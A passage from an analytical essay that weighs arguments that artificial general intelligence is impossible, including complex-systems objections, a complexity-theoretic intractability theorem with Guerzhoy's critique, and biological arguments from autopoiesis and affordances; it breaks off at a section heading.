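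Landgrebe and Smith think this is fatal for machine learning, which relies on samples. A network that performs well on its training data can be expected to perform well on new data only if those data are similar. But people keep doing and saying new things in a world that keeps changing, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

New situations are a problem for machine learning, but neither property is enough to make a system impossible to model. Peters's gamble isn't ergodic, yet anyone can simulate it in a few lines of code and calculate how the typical player will do. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, something besides non-ergodicity must explain why nobody can model those systems.

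Similarly, a program can handle a non-Markovian process by keeping a record of the past. A language model does this when it takes the whole preceding conversation as input, although that record includes only what was written down.

#### Does an AGI have to emulate a brain?

Rapaport grants that the brain is a complex system but asks whether cognition has to be one. He also rejects the premise that engineers have to emulate the brain, since an AGI only has to get results within the human range. He compares the argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The useful description may also be much coarser. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, that a balloonist doesn't have to track the atoms of gas in the balloon.

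The argument may depend on an ambiguity in the word "emulation". In a passage Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith define it as imitating an entity's behaviour. If that only means performing as well as people do, an AGI obviously has to emulate people, but its makers don't necessarily need a model of the brain. If it means reproducing how the brain works, they probably do need one, but it is doubtful that an AGI has to emulate people in that sense.

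Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect emulation, and say that nobody can model even a parrot's response to an unfamiliar situation at any level of exactness. But they also write in their book that inexact predictions aren't good enough for an AGI that takes over complex tasks from people. For self-driving cars, they ask for the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't perfect either, and that a self-driving car is safe enough if it has fewer serious accidents than they do. People make mistakes in other tasks too, such as when they misunderstand a pun or freeze in an emergency.

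#### Forecasting the weather and making weather

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can emulate the human mind only partially, just as a forecast partially emulates the weather. Weather is hard to forecast because small errors in measuring today's conditions grow rapidly. After about two weeks, a forecast for a particular day is nearly useless. Their book argues more generally that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality".

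But forecasting what one system will do is different from building another that behaves in the same general way. A weather model left running for a simulated century keeps producing storms, cold fronts and seasons much like the real ones. It can reproduce the kind of weather Paris gets even though it can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day. Anyone can build a second double pendulum that swings as wildly as the first, though they couldn't use either one to predict the other's motion. And people built steam engines long before anyone could fully analyse the turbulence inside them.

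AGI requires only the second kind of success. Building a machine that can hold a conversation doesn't require forecasting what a particular person will say. Smith thinks a machine must make highly reliable predictions of human behaviour to take part intelligently in a conversation, but people talk to one another without being able to do that.

Landgrebe and Smith come close to conceding the point. They write that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events and would not predict the brain's changing environment. The person whose brain was simulated couldn't predict it either. If the simulation had a body and senses and could respond to events as well as that person, it would be equally intelligent by any test of performance. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that intelligence is the ability to respond adequately to such events without preparation,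 which is different from forecasting them.

Rapaport thinks simulating cognition differs from simulating a storm, because cognition deals in information. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, so someone might object that a simulated intelligence wouldn't be intelligent. But if a program simulates a mathematician and prints a correct proof, the proof is real.

#### Could there be a model after all?

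The remaining premise is that nobody can ever have a predictive model of a complex system. Rapaport's basic objection is again that the failure of known types of model doesn't rule out unknown types.

He also doubts that Landgrebe and Smith have considered even all the known types. Their book says there are three kinds of logic that computers can handle. He names three more, including relevance logic, which AI researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on for about 40 years.

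The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right and the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate it. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, along with everything in the environment that affects them. They argue that nobody could ever measure all this.

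But their claim is that people can't obtain the models and measurements needed to compute a complex system's behaviour. They write that they don't claim the behaviour would be uncomputable if the system's dynamics were known. They describe themselves as strict materialists and accept that simulating a brain might be possible in principle, even if the models are unobtainable in practice. So although they call AGI mathematically impossible, their argument is about feasibility. Measuring every particle in a brain is the least feasible approach, and even projects that aim to emulate whole brains don't plan to do it.

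Landgrebe and Smith have a better reply to people who rely on the universal approximation theorem. According to this theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. They point out that the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It also assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate. These gaps mean the theorem can't prove that AGI is feasible, but they don't show that it is infeasible.

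### How they explain the success of language models

The first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out shortly before ChatGPT. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and extends it to language models. It also adds a discussion of practical intelligence, or knowing how to do something as opposed to knowing facts. Landgrebe and Smith say machines can't acquire this because nobody could ever provide the relevant training data.

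Smith argues that ChatGPT is narrow AI even though it can respond on almost any subject. Its training data fix the world it deals with, much as a video game's software fixes the world of the game. He says this is why it did well on questions about J. K. Rowling but invented facts about J. K. Nyíri, a Hungarian philosopher who appears far less often online. Even a future version that invented nothing would still deal with a world that never changes.

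Landgrebe and Smith add that language models don't understand anything, because written text preserves only a trace of what people meant by it. Like other arguments about meaning, this one doesn't establish a limit on how well a model can perform.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed, unpublished material will show that models can deal only with what was in their training data. That would limit the models' performance. But the AI system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture can't have found the proof in its training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the system only recombined familiar steps, but people prove most theorems that way too.

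Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high test scores are misleading, and some of their evidence is good. The best AI systems were scoring nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it because models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When researchers released a harder version that included unpublished code, leading models scored only about 23%. Landgrebe and Smith accept that some of this drop occurred because the tasks were harder.

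OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith treat this as another reason to distrust the scores. But some of the flawed tests rejected solutions that worked, which would make a model look worse than it was. Landgrebe and Smith accept that none of this shows that AGI is impossible, since a bad test of an ability doesn't prove the ability is missing.

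## The argument that learning human-level cognition is computationally intractable

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone could ever obtain an adequate model of the mind. Van Rooij and colleagues grant much more, accepting that cognition is a kind of computation and therefore that some program would behave as people do. But they claim that nobody can find such a program by training on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

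In *Radboud Universiteit AI wordt nooit slimmer dan mens* (2024), an article in the Dutch trade publication Computable, the paper's lead author, Iris van Rooij, calls creating AGI "impossible", though she means infeasible. The paper quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

### NP-hard problems

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some procedure solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. If the number of steps grows exponentially, as 2<sup>*n*</sup> does, each extra unit of input doubles it. The last column of the table is based on a computer that does 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, roughly the speed of a leading scientific supercomputer.

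| Size of input (*n*) | Steps at *n*<sup>3</sup> | Steps at 2<sup>*n*</sup> | Time for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | far less than a billionth of a second |
| 30 | 27,000 | 1.1 billion | a billionth of a second |
| 60 | 216,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | about a second |
| 100 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40,000 years |
| 117 | 1.6 million | 1.7 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 5 billion years |
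| 266 | 19 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>80</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>54</sup> years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more units of input in the same time. Even small inputs can have an enormous number of possible values. The University of Salzburg lecture *What is Intelligence?* points out that 34 bytes of memory, enough for a sentence of about six words, have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

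NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, and proofs of intractability like this one assume they are right.

Mathematicians often prove that a problem is NP-hard by a reduction, which shows that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for a problem already known to be NP-hard. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a parent who has to schedule meetings, shopping and dental appointments, and a child who colours maps with three crayons so that no two neighbouring areas match. The parent can easily turn any scheduling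 task into a map, and the coloured map back into a schedule. If the child could colour every map quickly, the parent could therefore schedule anything quickly. Scheduling is NP-hard, so colouring maps must be NP-hard too.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution, *D*, of situations and the behaviours people show in them. The examples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and has to find a program that behaves roughly as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and define it as follows:

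- Each situation *s* is a string of up to *n* bits, so *n* measures how complicated situations can get.
- Each behaviour is also a string of bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains the ones that people might show in situation *s*.
- The program can be at most *K* bits long. *K* represents the memory Ingenia has available.
- The program, *A*, has to choose a human behaviour slightly more often than a random guess would: Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

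The margin *ε*(*n*) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of ten of them. A random guess is then right 1% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, a program that is right 1.01% of the time is good enough. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*.

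The definition also allows every candidate program to run quickly, so the difficulty must come from finding the program rather than running it.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that AI-by-Learning is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia theorem. They prove it by reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, the solver is given a number *k* and can draw pairs (*x*, *y*) from a distribution, where *x* is a string of bits and *y* is a single bit. The solver must decide which of two cases holds, and is promised that one of them does. Either some fast program of length at most *k* always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program that short predicts *y* noticeably better than a coin toss.

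The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are very different.

Now suppose that somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour that goes with it, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method on these pairs to get a program.
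3. Test the program on new pairs and count how often it predicts *y* correctly.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program does noticeably better than a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the learning method has a reasonable chance of finding one that beats a coin toss, and repeating the method makes success almost certain. For example, a method that works one time in 100 has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. If no short program beats a coin toss, the method can't produce one that passes the test. Either way, the answer is almost certainly right. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara's result rules out.

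The proof depends on the size limit. In the "chance" case, a program longer than *k* might still predict *y* well. If the learning method could return longer programs, a good score would no longer show which case was true. So the theorem shows that it is hard to find a program that fits in a given amount of memory, and an engineer with memory to spare doesn't have quite the same problem. Van Rooij and colleagues say that an engineer who buys more memory just gets a larger *K*. Their general point probably still holds, because cryptography gives separate reasons to think some distributions are hard to learn however much memory the learner has.

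#### What they conclude from it

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which impresses people in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They think the same is true of AI models of single abilities such as language or reasoning, because each ability also covers an unlimited range of situations. They also don't think building the parts separately would help. If the parts were easy both to make and to put together, the whole would be easy to make, which would contradict the theorem.

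In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) illustrate the resources required by writing that the Sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. If learning took 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, the computer in the table would need that long once situations reached 117 bits, or about 15 characters of text. But NP-hardness implies only that no polynomial number of steps is enough for every case (assuming, again, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution), not that 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps are needed. It also doesn't determine how large *n* has to be before the computation becomes impractical.

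Van Rooij and colleagues also use the theorem against people who say that AGI is inevitable. They argue that nobody can say this without a tractable procedure that is guaranteed to find AGI. That is a fair demand of someone who claims a guarantee, but people often find things without such a procedure, as they did with antibiotics.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that the proof is about a different problem from the one van Rooij and colleagues describe. He points out that they use *D* for two things. When they introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The proof needs the broader meaning because it gives the learning method whatever pairs the Perfect-vs-Chance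 problem supplies, and these don't have to resemble human behaviour. A method could be very good at learning human behaviour and still be useless on those pairs.

Likewise, the child in the crayon example might quickly colour any map of real countries and still be no help to the parent, because the parent's appointments turn into maps that look nothing like maps of real countries.

Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. Guerzhoy contrasts this with behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. A fast program can produce endless examples of such behaviour, but a learner who doesn't already know the function has little hope of predicting the next one. Guerzhoy says that if the theorem only means that some distributions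 like this can't be learned, it was already well known, and he cites a paper from 1984.

A proof of this kind couldn't apply to a single distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program produces human behaviour. If that program fits within *K*, then there is a very fast learning method that ignores the data and prints the program. Nobody knows how to write this method, so engineers can't use it, but it exists mathematically, and the theorem is that no fast method exists. The theorem can be true only because it requires one method to work for a huge range of distributions.

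#### The ImageNet test

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out something a neural network has already done. The proof uses no facts about people, so "human behaviour" could be replaced throughout with "ImageNet labels", the labels in a large collection of photographs. The conclusion would then be that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to classify them well in 2012. Guerzhoy says this leaves three possibilities: the definition doesn't capture what people mean by "intractable", the proof is flawed, or the network did something intractable.

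Another of Guerzhoy's examples is learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. This is easy however large the images are, yet the same substitution would "prove" that it is intractable. The example avoids an objection that defenders of the theorem could raise about ImageNet, which is that ImageNet is a fixed task, whereas the theorem is about what happens as situations get more complicated.

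#### Worst cases

The theorem is a worst-case result, meaning that for any fast learning method, there is some distribution on which the method fails. To show that AGI is infeasible, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the distributions on which every practical method fails.

Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so as to meet every condition on a list. SAT is NP-hard in general. But if each condition involves at most two variables, as in "Ann or Bob must come", there is a fast method however long the list is. So the NP-hardness of SAT doesn't show that any particular SAT problem is hard to solve.

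Van Rooij and colleagues say that AGI must be at least as hard as their theorem suggests, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a very low standard to meet. Guerzhoy replies that these assumptions make the problem easier, but that letting the distribution be almost anything may make it harder. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem.

This matters more because the standard is only to do better than chance. A random string of a hundred letters is almost never something a person would say in reply to a question, while a chatbot's answer often is. Chatbots therefore already do far better than chance, at least in ordinary conversation, which suggests that human conversation isn't one of the worst cases.

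#### Could the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy doesn't rule out a better proof, but he thinks it would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at finding some patterns than others. No method is best on every possible problem, but a method can suit a particular kind of problem very well. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits natural images. There may be no design that suits human behaviour equally well, or there may be one that people never find, but nobody has proved either.

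One way to repair the proof would be to find some human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, so someone could compute a cryptographic function by hand, and a learner who saw only the results couldn't predict them. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become easy if the data include the person's working or if the algorithm's code is somewhere in the training data, and that it is hard but uninteresting if the data leave out everything useful. Nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, so a machine's failure to do so isn't a reason to deny that it is intelligent.

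Guerzhoy stresses that he hasn't proved the opposite either. For all he has shown, human behaviour could be intractable to learn.

### Have the authors replied?

One possible reply, which Guerzhoy reports, is van Rooij's point that the proof uses only distributions that a fast program can sample from, not completely arbitrary ones. This restriction is reasonable, since human behaviour presumably belongs to that class if cognition is tractable. But Guerzhoy answers that the class also includes distributions full of ungrammatical gibberish, so we learn very little about human behaviour from knowing that it belongs there.

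Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without addressing his objection. In a footnote, they say the theorem shows that AI can't predict human-level performance "in a domain-general sense", though AI may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks. That would explain why ImageNet was learnable. But nothing in the proof distinguishes general tasks from narrow ones. The behaviour in Perfect-vs-Chance is a single bit, and van Rooij and colleagues say the problem has no special connection to human cognition. To use this reply, they would need a new argument that generality makes human behaviour hard to learn.

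In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University press release about the 2026 article, van Rooij still says that technology companies won't even get close to human-level cognition, however many resources they use.

Even if Guerzhoy is wrong, the theorem also doesn't apply to some routes to AGI. It is about learning from samples of human behaviour, so it doesn't cover copying the structure of a brain, or a system that learns by trial and error which actions work. It also doesn't cover a machine that does every task well in ways no human would.

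### Why didn't intractability stop evolution?

Evolution produced human cognition with far more resources than any AI company has, but the extra resources wouldn't help much if the computation required grew exponentially. By Cotra's estimate, evolution used about 13 orders of magnitude more computation than the largest AI models. If the computation required doubled with every extra bit needed to describe a situation, that would be enough to handle situations only 43 bits longer, or about five characters of text.

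Van Rooij and colleagues don't discuss this when they set out the theorem's implications, but they have several possible answers.

They could say that evolution solved a different problem. It kept whatever survived and reproduced, and didn't have to match examples of human behaviour. "Human behaviour" is just our name for what one of the results does. Anyone can easily shuffle a pack of cards into an order that had a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, but getting that same order again by shuffling is practically impossible. Evolution may be like the first shuffle, while Ingenia has to reproduce its result.

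This is a good answer, but it makes the theorem less relevant to AGI. If evolution could produce general intelligence without aiming at a particular pattern of behaviour, engineers may be able to as well, since an AGI doesn't have to behave like a person.

Another possible answer is that evolution was lucky. An intractable problem can still have solutions, and a search can find one by chance. Because of the observation selection effect, we can't infer from our own existence whether evolution found human intelligence this way. If it did, engineers couldn't count on a similar search to succeed.

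Finally, the problem evolution faced may have been much easier than the worst case. The world is full of regularities, such as gravity and the seasons, and a small improvement in an animal's brain often slightly improves its chances of survival. Guerzhoy makes essentially the same point about human behaviour. If the world's structure made the search manageable for evolution, it may do the same for machine learning, although the two searches differ enough that this isn't guaranteed.

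### Is a fast-thinking mind hard to evolve?

Three of the researchers who presented the Ingenia theorem had already examined a related question about evolution. Rich and colleagues began with a puzzle about how people make decisions. On the classical view, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Finding that action is intractable in general, yet people make decisions all the time.

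Cognitive scientists have proposed several kinds of mind that avoid the problem:

- A resource-rational mind balances the quality of a decision against the cost of thinking about it.
- An adaptive toolbox is a collection of simple rules of thumb, each suited to certain situations.
- A massively modular mind consists entirely of specialised parts, such as one for detecting cheats.

Each of these can make decisions quickly, but only if something has already selected the right rules or modules. Their supporters usually say that evolution selected them.

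Rich and colleagues modelled how hard it would be for evolution to do that job. In their model, evolution faces a set of situations, a set of actions and a score for how well each action works in each situation. It has to find a mind of the required kind whose average score reaches some minimum. They proved that this is intractable for all three kinds, using a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. For example, a group of people want to share taxis, and there is a list of trios willing to ride together. The problem is to decide whether some choice of trios puts everyone in exactly one taxi.

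The problem remains intractable even if evolution only has to find something good enough, because the proof allows the minimum score to be anything above zero. Rich and colleagues argue that evolution's randomness and lack of a goal don't make the problem tractable either, because random searches face the same limits as other kinds of computation.

Unlike a mind that thinks fast, the classical rational mind is tractable to evolve. With a short, fixed program, an agent can go through every combination of actions and situations and choose the best action. Evolution only has to produce that program and doesn't have to tailor it to the environment. But the agent then has an intractable amount of thinking to do.

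Rich and colleagues' results show that no procedure can reliably find a suitable mind for every possible set of situations. Human minds evolved in only one world, so the paper doesn't conclude that they couldn't have evolved. Rich and colleagues suspect that this world is "friendly", meaning that it tends to present tasks that both minds and evolution can solve, though they say this isn't yet an explanation. They also think it likely that minds set up many of their own strategies, rather than getting them all from evolution.

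The results suggest that it would be a mistake for AI developers to try to work out the right trick for every situation in advance. It may be easier to build a general method that learns its own tricks, as developers already do when they train a network.

But a general method can be easy to write and still be too slow to use. A program that compares every possible plan needs only a few lines of code. With ten options at each of 40 steps, it would have 10<sup>40</sup> plans to compare, and even at 10<sup>18</sup> plans a second that would take over 300 trillion years. A practical AGI would have to do what people do and find good plans without checking them all. Neither theorem shows whether a machine can learn to do that in our world.

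## The argument that only living organisms can be generally intelligent

Some biologists think people can choose sensibly among endless options because they are alive. An organism has needs, so some things matter to it and it can ignore nearly everything else. On this view nothing matters to a computer program, and more computing power wouldn't change that.

The argument starts from autopoiesis, or self-making, a term the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. A living thing continually makes and repairs its own parts. In a cell, chemical reactions turn nutrients into proteins, fats and other molecules. The fats form the membrane around the cell, and some of the proteins sit in the membrane and control what passes through it. This keeps conditions inside the cell right for new proteins to fold into their working shapes, and the folded proteins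 drive the reactions that produce more proteins and fats. A car factory, by contrast, relies on other factories to make its machines.

Theorists call this loop, in which the parts produce one another, organisational closure. The cell is still open in another sense, since it dies without food and energy from outside. A candle flame also keeps itself going while its fuel lasts, but it lacks organisational closure because it doesn't make its own wick.

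### Jaeger's comparison of organisms and algorithms

The biologist Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, bases a case against AGI on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

The first is that only a system that makes itself can set its own goals. A cell's most basic goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's goals come from a programmer or from whoever decided what to reward in training. Jaeger thinks this is true even of language models, because somebody set them the task of completing text.

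It isn't obvious why a bacterium's goals should count as its own, since natural selection gave bacteria their tendency to swim towards food much as training gives a network its tendencies. Jaeger could answer that whether a goal is a system's own depends on how the goal relates to the system, not on where it came from. A bacterium that stops finding food falls apart, whereas a program does nothing to keep itself in existence, and anyone can store, erase and reload it unchanged. This difference is real, but it doesn't show whether a system needs such goals to be good at anything.

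Jaeger's second difference is that organisms, unlike computers, do not separate hardware from software. Engineers keep the two separate so that one computer can run any program. In a cell, DNA codes for the enzymes that read and copy it, so the "software" produces the "hardware" that runs it. A robot's program can affect the world only through sensors and motors that someone has supplied.

The third is that algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem is well defined, while organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. In a large world, an organism has to decide what its problem is before it can solve it. It can't do this by searching all the facts for the relevant ones, because it would need to know what was relevant to set up the search. AI researchers have struggled with a version of this, the frame problem, since the 1960s.

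Jaeger says that even a bacterium copes with the problem of relevance, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. But these mechanisms are inherited receptors that respond to some chemicals and not to others, so the bacterium doesn't work out what is relevant. Training can likewise make a network tend to respond to some features of its input and ignore the rest, without any search for what is relevant.

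Algorithms are probably not confined to small worlds, either. A poker program has to act while its opponents' cards are hidden, and the opponents may be bluffing. Poker has fixed rules, so Jaeger could reply that its world is still small. But a robot in a stranger's kitchen has to work from a partial view of a room that no programmer has described.

Jaeger concedes that algorithms already outdo people at many well-defined tasks, and he sees no reason to think that programs can't emulate self-making at some level. He calls AGI "extremely unlikely" within the current framework of AI research, and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory.

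### New uses for an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman had argued for a stronger conclusion the year before, that no algorithm can be generally intelligent. Their argument relies on affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson for what the surroundings offer an agent, for good or ill. A step offers a chance to climb, and a locked door stops someone from going in. In outline, Roli and colleagues argue:

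1. A general intelligence has to be able to improvise, which means finding and exploiting new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and nobody can deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from the categories and rules it starts with.
4. Therefore, no algorithm can find a use that wasn't already implicit in those categories and rules.
5. Therefore, no algorithm can be generally intelligent.

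One of their examples is a car's engine block. Someone could also use it as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Nobody can infer that it will open a coconut from the fact that it makes a good paperweight, because a paperweight only has to be heavy.

Roli and colleagues then imagine a robot that has to open coconuts. Throwing them against a wall doesn't work, and the only tool available is an engine block that the robot has been using as a paperweight. If the robot moves at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it may also push the block to the left or tip it over. They ask how the robot could tell that "hard and sharp" will be useful and "move to the left" won't. If success takes several steps, the robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut opens. They conclude that it would have to rely on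 luck, unless a programmer had already given it the knowledge it needed.

They say the robot could deduce the answer if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. These facts are general knowledge rather than specific to opening coconuts with engine blocks, and a person in the same position would presumably rely on something similar.

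Roli and colleagues reply that if the opportunity was predefined, the robot hasn't discovered anything. But a robot can know about hard corners in general without having a list of uses for engine blocks. If finding a new use by drawing on general knowledge doesn't count as discovery, then people who find new uses that way aren't discovering anything either.

A robot without this knowledge would have a harder time, but it wouldn't have to rely on luck alone, because it can check whether it has achieved its goal of opening the coconut. If a coconut cracks against the corner, the robot can try the same movement again, and later try it on other hard objects. Long sequences of steps with no feedback are a serious problem for machine learning. They are a problem for animals too, and both robots and animals can make such tasks easier by practising on simpler ones first.

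#### Finding things that nobody can list

The second premise may well be true. But the fact that nobody can list all the uses of an object doesn't show that a program can't find new ones.

Mathematics has clear examples of the difference. No program, even on a future computer, can list every program that runs for ever without also listing some that stop. Yet a simple program can find as many programs that run for ever as anyone wants, for example by writing ones that count upwards without end. So even if the uses of an engine block were impossible to list in the same strict sense, it would follow only that no program could find all of them, and people can't do that either.

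A program can look for uses without having a list of them to choose from, but it needs a way to produce candidates, such as different movements of the robot's arm, and a way to check whether one has worked.

#### Is the space of possibilities fixed?

Roli and colleagues have a better answer than this suggests. They argue that the space of possibilities in the world is not fixed, whereas every candidate in the mathematical example belongs to a set defined in advance, the set of all programs.

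Roli and colleagues compare an algorithm's world to LEGO bricks, which fit together only in certain ways. The shapes of the bricks determine every model that anyone could build, even if there are infinitely many. If people also have sticky tape and a cutter, they can join the bricks at any angle and cut them into any shape, so nobody can say in advance what the pieces will be or which of their properties will matter. Each new use can also suggest new goals, which lead to further uses. Roli and colleagues think an algorithm can only recombine the bricks it was given, whereas an organism can invent new kinds of piece.

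How limiting this is depends on how small the bricks are. Every English novel is an arrangement of a few dozen letters and punctuation marks, so the space of possible novels is fixed, but novelists still write new things. A robot's basic pieces can be just as small if its program works with the brightness of each point in a camera image and the force of each motor. The space of all sequences of images and movements is also fixed, and it includes sequences in which the robot cuts a brick and tapes the pieces together. Human senses are limited in the same way, since an eye has a fixed number of light-sensitive cells.

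Roli and colleagues could reply that raw signals aren't enough, because the robot also has to pick out the patterns that matter. Neural networks form their own categories in training. Roli and colleagues consider this objection, but answer that the designers still determine what the network can learn by choosing the form of the data and the measure of success. A network with no goal would have no basis for selecting one pattern over another.

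The argument now depends on the claim that an algorithm can't have goals and that without goals it has no affordances, and no longer on whether anyone can list the uses of things. But according to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), Gibson thought that affordances exist whatever the perceiver's immediate needs are, so a chair affords sitting even to someone who would rather stand. The robot in the example also does have a goal, because somebody told it to open coconuts, and a goal given by someone else seems to be enough to make a hard corner relevant.

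Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism's actions come partly from its own internal organisation. But two neural networks with different training can respond quite differently to the same input, because their weights differ. Although those weights came from earlier inputs, an organism's internal organisation also depends heavily on what happened to it and its ancestors.

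#### Evidence from simulated evolution

Roli and colleagues' best evidence comes from artificial life, a field where researchers try to create lifelike processes in computers. In a program called Avida, small digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. Some evolve into parasites, which live off the others. But Avida and similar simulations have always stopped producing more complex organisms after a while. Roli and colleagues think that no algorithm can avoid this, because the organisms can exploit only what the programmers built into the simulated world. For example, Avida's organisms can start eating a new food only if a programmer has already made it edible.

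This fits their theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the simulated worlds are too small and plain. Real organisms evolved on a whole planet full of physical detail to exploit, and Avida offers almost none. Robots can explore the same physical world as organisms, so the limits of simulated worlds aren't good evidence about what robots can discover.

### Rosen's closed loop

Roli and colleagues present their argument as a complement to an older, more mathematical one by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed that organisms have no computable model. He developed the idea from the 1950s onwards and set it out in his book *Life Itself* (1991).

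Rosen borrowed two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. When a baker makes bread, the flour is the material cause and the baker is the efficient cause, which does the making. Rosen asked what makes the makers inside an organism. Enzymes make the cell's materials, so something has to make the enzymes, and something has to make whatever makes the enzymes. To stop this from going on for ever, he joined the ends of the chain. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out his loop in three equations:

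- *B* = *f*(*A*). Metabolism, *f*, turns nutrients, *A*, into the cell's products, *B*.
- *f* = Φ(*B*). A repair process, Φ, uses those products to rebuild the metabolism.
- Φ = *B*(*f*). The products themselves act as a process that rebuilds the repair process.

Everything that makes a part of the system is now made inside the system, and only the nutrients come from outside. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation" and thought this is what it means to be alive. He also gave a proof that a computer can't simulate one. He argued that the parts of a computer model have to be separable, so each part would need a separate part to make it, and the chain would never end.

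Mossio and colleagues replied by solving the equations in lambda calculus, a mathematical language that can express anything a computer can compute. In lambda calculus the same expression can act on others, be acted on, or be the result, which is just what *B* has to do in Rosen's loop. Writing *fA* for "*f* applied to *A*" and combining the three equations gives a single condition on the metabolism:

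*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*)

So *f* has to be an expression that the right-hand side turns back into *f*. Lambda calculus has a standard method for constructing such an expression, the fixed-point operator. The result amounts to a program *f* that outputs a program *B*, which outputs a program Φ, which outputs *f* again. Mossio and colleagues call this "a quite ordinary circularity" in programming.

#### Does the computation have to stop?

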